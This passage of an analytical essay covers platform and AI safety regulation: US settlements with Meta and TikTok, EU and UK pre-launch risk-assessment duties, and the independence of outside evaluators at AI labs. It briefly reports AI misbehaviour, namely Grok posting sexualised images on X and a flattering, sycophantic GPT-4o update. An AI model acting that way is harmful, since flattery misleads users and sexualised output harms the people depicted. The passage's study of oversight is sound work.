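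TikTok first responded with a cheaper deal, settling with Alabama in September for $116.2 million, with another $183.8 million to follow if enough other attorneys general also settle. Keller calls its product commitments "pretty weak" compared with Meta's. Under Meta's settlement, a state that gives a rival more favourable terms for comparable claims must adjust its arrangement with Meta to match, so a weak deal with TikTok could also weaken Meta's obligations.

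The clearest sign of success would be a fall in the total time teenagers spend on apps at night, not just on Instagram. But Meta's conditions for its rivals are time limits, age checks and money. None requires TikTok or YouTube to test anything, so the companies could all join and still compete by skipping safety tests.

### Europe's duty to assess before launch

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess how their services could contribute to serious risks, including harm to children and to people's mental health, every year and before launching any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine for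 Meta in 2025 would have been about $12 billion, roughly the same as the guaranteed part of its settlement with the states.

A duty like this makes it expensive for a company to remain ignorant of its product's risks, whether or not anyone is later hurt. In the earlier example, the company saved $5 million on average by not testing. If it had a 1 in 20 chance of being caught, a fine of more than $100 million for skipping the assessment would outweigh that saving.

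The TikTok Lite case shows how quickly the duty can work. In April 2024 TikTok launched this smaller version of its app in France and Spain with a programme that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission asked for the risk assessment that TikTok should have done before the launch, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards, citing the risk of addiction, especially among children. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently.

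The Commission's case against TikTok took 105 days. The US states sued Meta in October 2023, according to PPC Land, and got their judgment almost three years later. The Commission was faster partly because it did not have to prove that the rewards had hurt anyone. TikTok had to show that it had considered the danger, whereas inside a company the burden of proof usually falls on safety staff.

Yet nobody learned whether the rewards made people use the app compulsively. TikTok could have tested this in a small experiment with adults, but by then dropping the programme was easier. The duty stopped a risky launch without producing a safety test. That may have been the right outcome for vouchers, but it would be worse for a feature that many people valued.

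The Commission has moved much more slowly against features that were already in place. It opened a wider investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and announced its preliminary findings on addictive design two years later. It objected to TikTok's combination of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It also said TikTok had not properly assessed the effects on users' wellbeing and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children used the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok rejected the findings. At this stage a company can reply or offer changes before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

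The signs that TikTok allegedly disregarded are figures that any social media company collects to measure engagement. If the Commission is right, TikTok already had much of the data it needed for a safety test but did not use it for that purpose.

### How the British duty differs

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services, small as well as large, to carry out a new risk assessment before making any significant change to their design or operation. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

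Ofcom has also gone further than the EU in connecting risk assessment to experiments. Under its code of practice on illegal content, certain higher-risk platforms that test recommender changes on users should also measure whether those changes would expose people to more illegal content. This is close to a required guardrail metric, but the code does not set a limit at which a launch must stop, and companies can choose to meet their duties in other ways.

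This part of the code would require the video app to look for illegal material in both groups of its experiment, but not for legal videos that dwell on loneliness or extreme dieting. Under Ofcom's separate code for children, however, platforms should keep material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. Counting this material in each group would show whether a new setting had let more of it through.

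Neither law prevented Grok from posting large numbers of sexualised images on X around New Year 2026. That January, Ofcom and the Commission both opened investigations, in part to establish whether X had assessed the risks before making the relevant changes. X either skipped the assessment despite the threat of a fine, or launched after one that was poor or had no authority over the decision.

### Whether assessment becomes paperwork

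An assessment can be a hundred pages long and contain no measurements. In 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of European advocacy and research organisations, complained that the first assessments platforms published under the DSA paid too little attention to risks created by design, and gave too few figures to show whether the companies' protections worked. A team that has to produce a document for every launch may also come to treat the work as a formality. A former Meta director said this had happened with some of the company's self-assessments.

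Regulators could get companies to assess harm more honestly by asking them to put a number in each forecast. Suppose the company behind the video app predicts that its new setting will raise the share of teenagers who see self-harm videos by less than 2%. Comparing users who have the setting with the holdout group will later show whether the prediction was right. After fifty launches, the regulator would know how accurate the company's forecasts were. The assessment duty is working if the forecasts become more accurate and companies change some launches because of them.

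The burden on small services is a serious objection to mandatory assessment. In December 2024 the volunteer who ran LFGSS, a London cycling forum, announced plans to close it because of the work needed to comply with the Online Safety Act. A hobby forum runs no A/B tests and has so few users that almost no effect on harm would be detectable, so its operator would learn very little from a detailed assessment. The DSA's threshold of 45 million users avoids this problem but exempts a companion chatbot with a million lonely users, which may need testing much more than a cycling forum does. A threshold based on both the kind of product and its size would match the risk better.

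A duty to assess every significant change can also delay changes meant to protect people. TikTok's measure against clusters of similar videos might have had to wait for the same review as a new way to keep users scrolling. The length of the delay depends on what the law requires. If a platform is already running a two-week experiment, counting harmful videos in both groups need not prolong it, but waiting for a committee to approve the launch could add months. A regulator could reduce the delay by letting companies launch changes that have good evidence of reducing exposure to harmful videos while they complete the rest of the assessment.

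### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies have gone further than platforms in letting outsiders watch them work, mostly without being legally required to. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

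OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If the delay were long, millions of people could be using a model before they could read the evaluators' findings.

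The evaluators could help most with hidden results and competitive pressure. An outsider who sees a model during training can report a problem that the company would prefer not to mention. METR now works inside two direct rivals, so it may be able to tell whether both are keeping to similar standards, which neither company could easily check itself. That would make an agreement to slow down easier to trust. The companies have given the evaluators the right to look and to publish, but they still decide for themselves whether to release a model.

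Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). They made these commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump in September. The commitments are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

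Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, and will matter more than the hiring. OpenAI's procedures in April 2025 included no test for sycophancy, so an auditor who only checked whether the company followed them would probably have passed that month's flattering GPT-4o update. If the standards specify which harms a company must measure and what happens after a bad result, the same auditor could find a missing test before a launch.

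### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason not to upset it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this system for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

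Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't fully show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than most harm from a chatbot or a feed, so an inspector can more easily catch an auditor who invents a reading. A dishonest or timid technology auditor could more easily excuse a lenient finding by pointing to disagreement over what counts as harm.

Large platforms choose and pay their own auditors under the DSA. The law limits this conflict of interest by forbidding fees that depend on the result, restricting other work for the same client, and making companies change auditors after ten years. Meta's settlement gives the states a say in choosing the auditor. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the companies for access, which the companies give voluntarily and can decline to renew. An evaluator may therefore soften a finding to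 keep its access, even if no one asks it to.

Companies would lose some control under more independent arrangements. A regulator could choose the auditor from an approved list, pay it from a levy on the industry, and ask a different firm to repeat a sample of its tests. More people would then see confidential material, which is a concern when the tests involve weapons or unreleased models. But regulators already manage similar risks when they inspect banks and nuclear plants.

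Outsiders would know that embedding evaluators in companies can work if one evaluator published a finding its host company disliked, the company delayed or changed a model because of it, and the evaluator still had access the following year. To learn whether the arrangement usually works, outsiders would also need to know how many warnings evaluators gave and how many the companies ignored.
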